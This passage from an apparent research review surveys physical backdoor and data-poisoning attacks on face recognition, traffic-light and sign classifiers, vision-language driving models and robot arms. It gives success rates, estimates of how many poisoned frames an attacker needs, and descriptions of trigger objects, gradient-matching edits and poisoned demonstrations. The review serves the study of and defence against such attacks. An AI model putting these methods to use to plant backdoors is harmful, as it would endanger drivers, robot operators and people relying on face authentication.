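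In this second case, the model accepts the attacker because it rates two different faces as more similar when both have the same stripes. It learns nothing from the attack. The attack contaminates one person's record, and registering that person again under ordinary light should fix it.

The researchers tested the retrained version only in simulation. They further trained a face recognition network on 105 public figures, using 40 pictures of each. For each test, they chose one person as the victim and drew stripes onto 20 of that person's pictures. They then drew stripes onto the faces of 95 people who were not in the training set and gave each up to three attempts. With coloured stripes, the model identified them as the victim 89% of the time, and it still recognised the victim in 97.5% of pictures without stripes. Single-colour stripes worked 77% of the time.

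The attack's success depended heavily on the flicker rate. When all three colours flickered 110 times a second, the attack worked 81% of the time, but at 220 it worked only 6% of the time. The simulated camera exposed each row for 1/200 of a second, which is just over one full flicker cycle at the higher rate, so every row collected almost the same amount of light and the stripes nearly vanished. An attacker can choose the flicker but not the exposure time, which a camera on automatic may change between registration and attack.

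The physical test covered only the fixed model with a stored template, because most commercial systems worked that way. Five volunteers formed ten pairs, with the lamp about half a metre from one of two phones. Within three attempts, the attack succeeded for one to four of the ten pairs (10% to 40%), depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the success rate was 20% with the lamp a metre away and zero at 1.5 metres.

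The study's headline figures, up to 88% in simulation and 40% in physical tests, are therefore not a before-and-after comparison for the retrained model. The physical result is more fairly compared with simulated attacks on systems that used stored templates, which succeeded 82% to 88% of the time with coloured stripes. The researchers suggest several reasons for the drop: they had tuned the flicker on a different set of faces, real sensors add noise, automatic exposure changes the stripes, and the stripes may land in different places at registration and during the attack.

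Other researchers have developed attacks on stored templates further. The attack in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) contaminates the database of stored features during registration. In tests covering six models, five commercial services and three devices, its success rates were as high as 100%. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes an attack on systems that keep updating a template with newly accepted pictures. The attacker presents a series of intermediate faces that gradually shift the victim's template until the system accepts both the attacker and the victim. These results suggest that someone with no file access could realistically attack a stored template, but they don't show that the same person could plant a backdoor in the model.

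### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, retrained a model on altered scenes, but the scenes came from CARLA, a driving simulator. The model classified traffic lights as red, yellow or green. The researchers first trained it in one simulated town, where its accuracy was 99.57%. Its accuracy was 65.51% in a second town, where the lights looked different, so they retrained it there.

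The attacker installs electronic billboards next to traffic lights in the second town, or buys advertising space on existing ones. While the car collects data, each billboard shows a dog, a cat or a fish, depending on the colour of the light. The labels are correct, and the attacker does not tamper with the lights. After the model is retrained, the attacker changes which animal appears with which colour.

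When the model had been retrained without this pattern, its accuracy in the second town was 98.25%, even with billboards in view. The billboards alone therefore did not confuse it. After retraining on the matched pictures, its accuracy with the animals switched was much lower:

| Lights with billboards in training | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy with billboards at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at new locations |
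|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | No new locations left |

The results at new locations suggest that the model had learned something about the animals, instead of memorising a few junctions. However, the paper is unclear about which locations the figures cover: according to its text, the billboards were at different locations from those in training, but according to its chart, the results cover all locations in the town. If the chart is right, the figures may include some of the original lights.

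Moving the billboards by a few metres or using other pictures made little difference. Retraining only the last layers of the network, about a fifth of its parameters, weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 18 lights affected, accuracy at those lights was 74%, compared with 62% when the researchers retrained the whole network.

These figures measure general error, and Patel and colleagues don't report how often the model gave one chosen wrong answer, such as "green" at a red light. Random guessing among three equally common colours would be about 33% accurate, so the 33.89% could mean that the model had become useless.

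The model's 33.89% accuracy could also mean that the attacker had almost complete control. The paper describes the switch in two ways. In its account of the attack, the animals for red and green change places. If the animal for yellow stayed the same, a model that looked only at the billboards would be right about a third of the time, which is almost exactly the measured result. In its description of the test data, all three animals changed. A model that followed only the billboards would then always be wrong, so 33.89% accuracy would mean that the attack failed in about a third of cases. The second description is probably the one to use, since it concerns the data itself, but only a breakdown of the model's answers would show which reading is correct.

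No published study appears to have repeated either 2020 experiment with a real camera and a model retrained on its pictures. Related physical studies each omit part of that setup. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used photographs of traffic cones on closed roads to activate a backdoor, but did not train on those photographs. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used camera photographs to help plant a backdoor, but with false labels. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), two poisoned demonstrations per task were enough to redirect a robot arm in over half of the trials, but the attacker also supplied the arm's movements, which serve as the labels.

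### How many pictures would an attacker need?

Suppose a company has *n* clean frames and the attacker gets *m* triggered ones added to them. The poisoning rate *p* is then:

`p = m / (m + n)`

Solving for *m* gives the number of frames the attacker needs:

`m = pn / (1 - p)`

With 1,000,000 clean frames, a poisoning rate of 1% requires 0.01 × 1,000,000 / 0.99, or about 10,101, poisoned frames. A camera that keeps two frames a second would record them in 84 minutes. A rate of 0.1% would take about eight minutes, and 5% would take a little over seven hours.

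Those times assume that the trigger and the target class stay in view continuously. A car might see a speed-limit sign for five seconds, which gives ten frames. The attacker would then need about 1,010 passes. If 100 of the company's cars passed the sign every day, this would take ten days. If the company kept only one frame from each pass, it would take more than three months.

The trigger would appear in much more than 1% of the target class. If the million clean frames include 20,000 of speed-limit signs, adding 10,101 triggered ones would put the trigger in about a third of all speed-limit frames.

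By this measure, the billboard attack was large. The researchers collected 37,200 pictures with billboards in the second town, or about 1,000 per light if each light contributed equally. The smallest attack, with three billboards, would then have affected about 8% of the training pictures. To reach 8% in a dataset with a million clean pictures, an attacker would need to add about 87,000 pictures containing the trigger.

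### Near-duplicates and frame selection

Ten thousand frames from a camera parked in front of one sign are less useful to an attacker than 10,000 different photographs, because they all have the same background, angle and weather. The model could learn to link the label with any of these instead of the trigger, so the trigger may not work when the attacker later uses it somewhere else.

The billboard data probably contained many near-duplicates, because the simulator recorded 60 frames a second and 1,000 pictures of one light could come from as little as 17 seconds of driving. Near-duplicates don't make planting a backdoor impossible, since the attack still worked to some extent with the billboards at new locations. But the test took place in the same town as the training, and a simulated town has far less variety than a real one.

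The LED study raises a similar problem. Its researchers note that 20 striped pictures correspond to roughly one second of video at 25 frames a second. But their public-figures simulation used 20 separate pictures of the victim, not consecutive frames of someone sitting still. The model could well learn less from a one-second recording.

Dataset owners often remove duplicates. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that an attacker can get past a filter for exact copies by adding a little noise to each picture. A camera does this automatically, because its sensor noise differs from frame to frame. A company that keeps only frames that look clearly different from one another would be harder to flood with triggered images. But a company that looks for unusual frames to improve its model might select the triggered ones because they look strange.

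### Does the number or the share matter?

The calculation above assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number of pictures is enough, a larger dataset offers no extra protection.

Carlini and Terzis tested this with a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They added a small patch to some of the pictures and gave those pictures captions describing the attacker's chosen class. Up to a point, the number of poisoned pictures mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack was about equally strong in a dataset of 50,000 and one of 3,000,000, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong in datasets of up to about a million pictures and weakened in larger ones.

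*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports similar behavior in text models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of very different sizes, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. For images, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) reports no consistent trend when the dataset grows and the poisoning rate stays at 1%. The same poisoning rate can therefore produce a strong attack in one dataset and a weak one in another.

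The LED simulation also fits this pattern. The researchers repeated it with a second dataset of 1,283 people, about 12 times as many as in the first, and again put stripes on 20 pictures of one victim. The success rate fell only slightly, from 89% to 86%. But each victim had 40 training pictures in both datasets, so the striped share of the victim's pictures also stayed the same. The result can't show whether the model needed 20 striped pictures or a large enough share of the victim's pictures.

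Dao and colleagues had the same limitation when they enlarged their face dataset from 100 to 400 people for their main attack, which uses edited pictures. They kept the number of poisoned pictures and their share of the target's pictures the same. The success rate stayed above 80% throughout for two pairs of people. For a third pair, it dropped from 93% to 68% with 200 people, then rose to 87% with 400. For the other two pairs, it fell from 93% to between 50% and 60% with 400 people.

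Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 pictures, which a camera recording two frames a second would collect in two and a half minutes. But the attacker chose the captions for those pictures, which made the patch the only useful clue. With honest labels, the face or the sign is always a competing clue, and more pictures may not help. When Dao and colleagues doubled the share of unedited sunglasses photographs from 5% to 10%, the success rate for the four failing pairs stayed at 0%.

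## Does the attacker need the sensor if ordinary objects work as triggers?

Attacks on the sensor, the wiring or the camera's software take skill and equipment, and often physical access to the victim's device. If a model can learn to respond to sunglasses, the attacker can activate the backdoor without any of these by wearing a pair, and has little reason to control individual pixels.

Objects are also large. If a pair of sunglasses covers 100 by 30 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel face picture, it takes up 3,000 pixels, or 6% of the image, and ordinary denoising and compression won't remove it. The attacker doesn't have to match the camera's timing or know how its processor works.

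This argument is strong for activating a backdoor but much weaker for planting one, because the attacker still has to get the model to link the object with a wrong answer. In nearly all the successful experiments with objects, the researchers also controlled the labels, the stored files or the training. Robots that learn from demonstrations are the main exception, because whoever records a demonstration supplies both the scene and the action the robot learns.

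### Seven objects on ten faces

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports the most thorough test of ordinary objects as triggers. Emily Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with a Samsung phone, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs, 2,670 of them with a trigger and 535 without. The volunteers wore the objects, so the main experiments needed no image editing.

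For each object, the researchers combined 80% of the clean photographs with some of the photographs of people wearing the object, and labeled all of the latter with one target person's name. At their main poisoning rate of 25%, that works out at about 143 triggered photographs alongside 428 clean ones. They started from three networks already trained on faces and retrained the last two layers. They repeated this with each volunteer as the target and averaged the attack success rates:

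| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

With no trigger, the figure was about 10%, as expected when one person in ten is the target. Accuracy on clean pictures was at least 90% for every object except the earrings. The 85% for earrings on DenseNet is less impressive than it looks, because that model's clean accuracy was only 63%.

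Wenger and colleagues traced the earrings' poor results to their position. Face recognition models rely mainly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang beside it. When the researchers edited the photos to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate was 99%, compared with 69% off the face. Sunglasses and bandanas also did worse off the face, at 81% and 72%. Size was probably not the problem, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well. An attacker therefore can't rely on every object to work in every position.

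The researchers also ran a small object recognition test with nine kinds of object and a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. Clean accuracy and attack success both exceeded 90% once the poisoning rate reached 10%.

Researchers blurred the test photographs, compressed them as JPEGs or added noise to see whether camera processing would stop the attack. Sunglasses and bandanas kept working as triggers even when these changes noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures. With some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with clean accuracy. The researchers did not alter the training pictures, so the results show only how processing affects a trigger's ability to activate an existing backdoor.

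### What the false names did

All of these attacks used false labels. A photograph of one volunteer in sunglasses entered the training set under another volunteer's name. An attacker who controls only the scene could persuade someone to wear sunglasses in front of the camera, but an honest annotator would label the photograph with the wearer's real name.

Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies only part of the dataset, such as a dishonest crowdworker. They added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures, so the attacker controlled 10 of the 75 classes. A quarter of the attacker's pictures showed a volunteer wearing the trigger and were labeled as one randomly chosen public figure. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos worked at least 97% of the time, dot stickers 85% and white tape 68%.

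The attacker in this test doesn't have to photograph the public figure or alter existing pictures, but does have to submit a picture of a stranger labeled with the public figure's name. A reviewer who looked at the picture could notice the mismatch. A crowdworker who takes and labels pictures can carry out this attack, but someone who only walks past the camera can't.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* compares poisoned pictures labeled with the correct name to ones labeled with a false name. The researchers used one pair of people for each trigger and about 30 poisoned pictures in a training set of roughly 10,000. The attack success rate was 0% when the poisoned pictures showed the target wearing sunglasses or a fake beard and were labeled with the target's name. It was over 99% when they showed the other person wearing the same object but were labeled with the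 target's name.

These results also suggest that the 25% poisoning rate in Wenger and colleagues' main experiment was far more than some attacks need. The comparison isn't exact, because this backdoor had to work for only one person, not for everyone who wore the object. The researchers measured success on all their trigger photographs, including the half they had used to prepare the attacks, so new photographs could give lower success rates.

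### Planting with a pasted object

An attacker who can edit files may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean pictures, labeled them with false names and trained models on them. When they tested the models on people wearing the real objects, those objects activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

The comparison in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* was less favourable to pasting. All of the training pictures below had false labels, and the researchers tested every model on photographs of the real object:

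| Trigger | Part of the network retrained | Success after training on pasted objects | Success after training on photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last layer | 73% | 99% |
| Sunglasses | Whole network | 17% | Over 99% |
| Fake beard | Last layer | 86% | Over 99% |
| Fake beard | Whole network | 60% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Last layer | 73% | 90% |
| Tennis ball | Whole network | 27% | 73% |
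| Phone | Last layer | 35% | 78% |
| Phone | Whole network | 1% | 56% |

The researchers attribute the poor results for pasted objects to memorisation. They pasted the same image of the object each time, so a network could learn that exact image instead of the object's general appearance. The apparent size, lighting and position of a real tennis ball vary from one photograph to the next.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers and used poisoning rates of up to 40%, whereas the later experiments used less than 0.3%. Pasted triggers also work better when they vary more. The drawn laser spots described earlier worked well once the researchers varied their position and appearance. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, photographed from several viewpoints and inserted into training images at different places and sizes.

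### Correct labels, edited pictures

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* focuses on the Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attack, which changes the pictures instead of giving them false names. In the earlier example, the employee who passes for the chief executive has photographs of himself in the special sunglasses and can edit some of the stored photographs of the chief executive. The edited pictures keep their correct labels and don't show anyone wearing the sunglasses.

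The attacker first works out what a dirty-label attack would do to the model. During training, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The attacker calculates the gradient that the photographs of the employee in sunglasses would produce if they were labeled as the chief executive.

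The attacker then adds a faint pattern to each chosen photograph of the chief executive and adjusts the patterns to minimise:

`1 - cosine(gradient from edited pictures, gradient from mislabeled pictures)`

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite. As the cosine approaches 1, training on the correctly labeled pictures changes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabeled ones would. The outline of the sunglasses is visible in enlarged versions of the added patterns.

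In the main tests, the researchers changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255 and edited 10% of the target class, about 30 pictures. With sunglasses as the trigger, this version of the attack succeeded 95% of the time when they retrained only the last layer and 99% when they retrained the whole network. In the animal tests, a model classified cats photographed with a tennis ball as koalas 95% and 75% of the time, respectively, and cats photographed with a phone as red pandas 87% and 62% of the time. The animal figures are slightly higher than those for real photographs with false labels, though part of the difference for the fully retrained network could be chance.

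The attacker needs to guess which network design the victim will train, or prepare the edits on several designs that include the right one. In one test, edits prepared on a ResNet18 network worked 82% of the time on that design and less than 1% of the time on three others. Edits prepared on all four designs together worked between 87% and 94% of the time on three of them and 37% of the time on the fourth.

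The attacker can use the object to activate this backdoor without controlling pixels, but still needs pixel control to plant it. Each edited photograph has its own faint pattern, which the attacker calculates from the stored picture. An ordinary lamp or sticker couldn't produce these patterns.

### The trouble with common objects

In Wenger and colleagues' main attack, the model identifies anyone wearing the trigger as the target person, so a popular object such as sunglasses could quickly reveal the backdoor. The Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attack is meant to work for only one person, but Dao and colleagues found that the model also mistook other people for the target 12.5% of the time when they wore the fake beard and 13.9% of the time when they wore the sunglasses. Adding a term to the attacker's calculation reduced these rates to 3.9% and 2.5%.

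Objects that resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. When the intended wearer put on something that resembled the fake beard, the backdoor activated 51% of the time, compared with less than 1% for objects resembling the sunglasses. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that nobody notices but that rarely appears by accident.

Fluorescent ink is one way to get this control. In *FIGhost*, the attacker marks a traffic sign with ink that is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow red. The mark is heart-shaped so that it passes for graffiti. The attacker needs access to the sign to apply the ink, but can later activate the backdoor from a distance and leave the mark unlit when other cars pass.

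The researchers photographed the glowing mark at different distances and light levels, then used software to generate intermediate versions. They pasted the marks onto signs from German and Chinese datasets and gave the pictures false labels. They trained the models themselves because they assumed the attacker controls training and uploads the finished model for others to use. The marks in the training data came partly from real photographs, but they were added to the signs artificially.

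The main physical test used 104 pictures of real signs with glowing ink, taken from five metres away. Between 94% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, the dataset and the goal. The goals were to hide a sign, to make the model see a blank sign as a stop sign, and to make the model misread another sign as a stop sign. The success rate fell considerably beyond 20 metres, where the sign took up too little of the picture. In a separate test of the misreading attack, the success rate stayed at 96% or more when the training images were compressed, so this trigger can survive compression when the backdoor is planted as well as when it is activated.

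### A balloon and a driving instruction

Some experimental driving systems use a model that takes a camera image and a question, then answers in words. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained two such models to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when the image showed an object such as a traffic cone, a football or a red balloon.

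To make the training data, the researchers used image-editing software to add these objects to 3,000 front-camera frames from an existing driving dataset, rather than placing them on a road. A language model then rewrote the safe driving advice for each frame to include the dangerous action. The rewritten advice serves as a false label in this attack, and the attacker supplies the finished model to the driving company.

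Ni and colleagues also trained the model on the original version of each edited frame, paired with safe advice. This helped the model learn that the object determined which advice to give. When they trained it on the edited frames alone, it gave the dangerous answer for at least 96% of ordinary frames, which any test would reveal.

They tested one of the models on real photographs: 25 with traffic cones, 25 with footballs and 100 of people holding balloons. They took some of these themselves and found others online. The success rate ranged from 65% to 92%, with the highest rate for balloons, which made the model recommend sudden acceleration. A real balloon can therefore activate a backdoor that the attacker planted using computer-generated balloons. But the model was giving answers about still photographs, not controlling a car.

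### Objects in robot demonstrations

Many robot arms now learn from demonstrations. An operator steers the arm through a task by remote control while the system records the camera images and the arm's movements. A model trained on these recordings learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. Some models also take a written instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl".

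Researchers have tested backdoors in these models mostly in simulation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists several attacks with visual triggers, but only a few that used a real robot arm. The triggers in simulated tests are also simulated, so those tests provide no evidence about whether a trigger works when a real camera captures it.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor on two commercial industrial arms. The researchers modified 5 demonstrations, 10% of the total, by adding a common workplace object away from the task and changing the movement so that the arm dropped a part while lifting it, then trained the model in the usual way. The arm carried out the attacker's movement in 8 to 10 of 10 runs with the object present and did its normal job in 8 to 10 of 10 without it, depending on the arm and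 the task. The researchers describe adding the trigger to clean demonstrations and altering a segment of each, so they seem to have edited existing recordings instead of making new ones.

The trigger in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a blue cube with the word "magic" in the instruction. The researchers collected their own demonstrations on a real arm and poisoned 4% of them by inserting the cube into the images, adding the word to the instruction and replacing the arm's movements with a different sequence. The arm completed the attacker's task in 50% of real-world trials. The attacker must control the instruction when the robot is in use, so leaving a blue cube on the table isn't enough to activate the attack.

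A word alone can be a powerful trigger. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) shows that, in a real pick-and-place task, three poisoned demonstrations alongside 320 clean ones were enough to make a robot freeze whenever its instruction contained the trigger word. This result shows how much harm a few contributed recordings can do, though not how well an object would work as a trigger.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* uses an object alone as the trigger, with no change to the instruction. In simulation, the researchers replaced 5 of 500 training demonstrations (1%). The trigger was a computer-rendered cup whose colour pattern, size and position they had optimised to attract the model's attention. They wanted the robot arm to pick up the cup and put it on a plate, whatever its instruction. It did so in 86.4% of runs with the cup, and completed 95.2% of its normal tasks when the cup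 was absent.

The researchers got this result partly by controlling the training. They used separate sets of adjustable parameters for clean and poisoned demonstrations, so that the 495 clean ones wouldn't overwhelm the five poisoned ones, and then merged the parameters. When they used an ordinary-looking cup with the same training, the success rate was only 20.4%.

They also tested a real arm trained on 2 poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones, with a blue cup as the trigger. In 80 runs with the cup, the arm put it on the plate 46 times and failed its assigned task 72 times. The arm also failed in 32 of 80 runs without the trigger, so some of the failures with the cup present had nothing to do with the backdoor. The attacker's movement involved grasping the cup, so the demonstrators almost certainly had a real one on the table.

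The studies differ in who made the poisoned data and how the object got into it:

| Study | Who made the poisoned data | Trigger in training | Wrong answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | The researchers, with a phone | Real objects; pasted in one test | False names |
| *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* | The researchers, by editing stored pictures | No visible object, only faint patterns | None; labels correct |
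| *FIGhost* | The researchers, using existing sign pictures | Photographed and generated marks, pasted | False labels |
| Ni and colleagues | The researchers, using existing road pictures | Objects added by image-editing software | Rewritten driving advice |
| Zhang and colleagues | The researchers, from remote-control recordings | Object added to clean demonstrations | Changed arm movements |
| Li and colleagues, real arm | The researchers, from their own recordings | Cube inserted into the images | Replaced arm movements |
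| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, simulation | The researchers, in a simulator | Rendered cup | Arm movements towards the cup |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, real arm | The researchers, on the arm | Almost certainly a real cup | Arm movements towards the cup |

### Recording the scene and the action together

In a robot demonstration, the operator determines both the images and their labels, which are the arm movements recorded at the same time.

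Suppose a dishonest operator has to demonstrate how to put an apple in a bowl. The operator places a blue cup on the table and steers the arm to put the cup on a plate instead. The images show a real cup, and the recorded movements are the ones the arm made. The operator has created a poisoned example without tampering with the camera, editing a file or typing a false label.

If a passer-by puts the same cup on the table while an honest operator is working, the operator will still put the apple in the bowl, so the recording teaches the robot to ignore the cup. The yellow notes had the same problem. The passer-by can use the cup to activate a backdoor that somebody else has planted, but can't plant one, because the operator chooses the movement that gets recorded.

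A driver whose steering and braking become training data could be in a similar position to the dishonest operator, but none of these experiments tested this. An attacker who only has access to finished robot recordings is more like someone who edits photographs. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), for example, the attacker has complete access to the stored demonstrations and adds a visual trigger to them without falsifying the actions.

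A false demonstration may be easy to spot, because anyone who compared the video with the instruction would see the arm move a cup instead of an apple. The dropped parts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment look more like ordinary mistakes, but a company that discards failed attempts would discard them too. Zhang and colleagues say that models learn directly from demonstrations without an explicit check of what the movements mean, and that many demonstrations come from remote operators or crowdsourcing.

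Poisoned recordings alone may not give the attacker precise control at a low poisoning rate. In simulation, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also tested two older attacks that mix clean and poisoned demonstrations in ordinary training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they completed the attacker's task in only 7.6% and 14.8% of runs. The first attack, which used only an object as its trigger, still made the robot fail its assigned task in 93.6% of runs, compared with 5.6% for a model without a backdoor. An operator who contributes a few bad recordings might therefore be able to make a robot fail at its job without being able to choose what it does instead.

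## Who could realistically gain access at capture, and when would they prefer it?

Published backdoor attacks often assume more access than an outsider is likely to have. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, by Glenn Dawson, Muhammad Umer and Robi Polikar, criticises two common threat models for this reason.

In one scenario, the attacker controls the victim's training, either as someone with privileged access or as an outside contractor. Dawson and colleagues call this unreasonable, because any company that allowed it would already have suffered a catastrophic security failure. They add that few companies outsource training, and that a contractor caught planting backdoors would ruin its reputation.

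In the other, the attacker doesn't know the details of the training and spreads a faint, precise pattern over the whole image. Dawson and colleagues argue that the sensors in the systems most worth attacking can't add such a pattern, so the attacker could never activate the backdoor. This objection applies only to activation, since an attacker with file access could still have planted the pattern.

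They do accept one kind of attacker as realistic, a contributor to an image database that many people supply. This person might own the camera, choose the scene and write the label.

### Which attackers the criticism rules out

The argument about sensors holds for a camera that nobody has tampered with. Neither flickering lamps nor radio interference has produced a faint pattern with its own value for every pixel. An attacker who controls the camera's software can add any pattern, and an attacker who uses a laser pointer or sunglasses doesn't need such a faint pattern. The argument therefore rules out an outsider who relies on a faint full-image trigger, but few other capture-stage attackers.

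The argument about privileged access is harder to settle. One reply is that security analysts deliberately study stronger attackers than they expect. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) expect real attackers to have no inside knowledge of a car's models, but they still want a trusted auditor to have it so that the audit covers the worst case. This is a good reason to study powerful attackers, but it isn't evidence that anyone will obtain the access.

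Another reply is that companies get much of their data from people they don't know. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) lists web scraping, third-party uploads and crowdsourced annotation among the usual sources. Dawson and colleagues already accept that an attacker could contribute data, so the two sides mostly agree here. But an attacker's control differs across the three sources. Someone who uploads a picture controls the image and perhaps its label, while a crowdsourced annotator usually controls only the label.

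*The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers have tested the vast majority of defences only against attackers who control the training labels. The review calls this threat model unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic for an attacker who can only change what a camera sees.

Insiders are the most direct answer to Dawson and colleagues. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors and collects several insider cases. Most concern theft; for example, former Tesla engineers were accused of taking Autopilot code to a Chinese company. The case closest to poisoning involves an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, who allegedly sabotaged model training by modifying code. Little about the incident is public, and nothing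 suggests that the intern planted a backdoor, but it shows that even a junior employee may be able to interfere with training.

However, an insider who can edit the training files has little reason to plant a trigger at capture. In Dao and colleagues' sunglasses experiments, edited photographs planted a backdoor far more reliably than unedited ones did. Insiders are therefore a stronger reason to study file editing than to study capture.

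The exception is an insider at a different company. An employee of a contractor that writes camera software, a technician who installs cameras or a mechanic who services cars may have access to the camera but not to the company that trains the model. Dawson and colleagues' argument about reputation applies to a contractor's management, but less to one dishonest employee.

### How many organisations let outsiders reach their data

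In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked AI practitioners who could access their data and models. Their anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 271 people filled in at least part of it between April and July 2023. About 9% worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, and about 15% in healthcare.

Only 6.6% of the practitioners said third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said they could not. About 13 people, or 4.7%, said third parties could access both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as a backdoor attacker must.

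The practitioners gave outsiders much more access to the inputs of finished models than to training data. Nearly 40% let outsiders submit inputs. The most common arrangement, at 33%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the answers but not access the training data or the model. An outsider with this access could activate a backdoor but would need another way to plant it.

These figures support Dawson and colleagues, but they probably leave out much of the access that matters at capture. A company that trains on pictures from its own cars would presumably answer that outsiders can't access its training data, although anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only the channels practitioners know about.

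Closed datasets can also contain public data. Of the practitioners whose training data was closed to third parties, at least 42% used some public data and 47% used none. For 17%, public data made up more than half of the training set. An attacker could tamper with this data before they downloaded it.

The survey covers AI in general, not just vision. More than half of the practitioners worked with examples that had between 10 and 1,000 features (individual input values), whereas a 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528. Many of the answers must therefore concern spreadsheets, sensor logs or other small records, and companies that collect photographs could have quite different practices. Most of the sample came from Europe and North America.

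Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 20 assumed that the attacker could tamper with 10% to 30% of the training data. But in the survey, 30% of practitioners used no public data, and another 20% got less than a tenth of their data from public sources. In most of those cases, an attacker could not tamper with a quarter of the dataset without some other access to it.

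The survey gives Dawson and colleagues less support on outsourcing. It found that 48% of the practitioners took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. This differs from paying a contractor to do all the training, but it still gives the supplier a chance to plant a backdoor. The supplier wouldn't need to go near the customer's cameras until it wanted to activate the backdoor.

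Newer surveys are much smaller and don't update these figures. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those educated in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people in industry. One mentioned data poisoning, and another compared interference with a development pipeline to a supply-chain attack. One problem raised in the interviews was that even someone who inspects a supplier's data centre has to take its security on trust. These answers show that some practitioners know about the problem, but they don't show how many outsiders could exploit it.

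### What the car industry's risk ratings measure

In their survey of camera attacks, Kühr and colleagues rated each attack with the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO 21434. They gave each one a score from 1 to 4 for impact, based on the danger to people, the disruption to the vehicle and whether the attacker can choose the result. Another score from 1 to 4, for feasibility, depends on:

- how much the attacker must know about the system;
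- whether the equipment is standard, specialised or purpose-built;
- how close the attacker must get, which stands for the window of opportunity;
- whether the attack takes a layman, a proficient person, an expert or several experts.

They then combined the scores:

`risk = round(5 * impact * feasibility / 16)`

The lowest possible risk is 1. Kühr and colleagues' own formula multiplies by five after rounding, which could give only 1 or 5, but their published ratings fit the version above. They call a risk of 1 or 2 low, 3 medium, and 4 or 5 high. Three of the attacks show how this works:

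| Attack | Equipment | Distance | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False signal on the camera's data link | Several purpose-built devices | Under 10 cm | 3 | 1 | 1 (low) |
| Radio injection into a CCD sensor | Purpose-built | Under 1 m | 4 | 2 | 3 (medium) |
| Flickering laser aimed at a rolling-shutter camera | Specialised | Under 10 m | 3 | 4 | 4 (high) |

The attack on the data link can do major harm, but it requires a group of experts with physical access to the wiring. Radio injection has a higher impact score and can work without contact. The laser attack works from metres away and requires no inside knowledge of the system.

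Kühr and colleagues rated four of the seven rolling-shutter attacks in the survey as high risk, two as medium and one as low. One of the high-risk attacks works only within half a metre, but it can cause severe harm. They rated all four attacks on image processing as medium risk.

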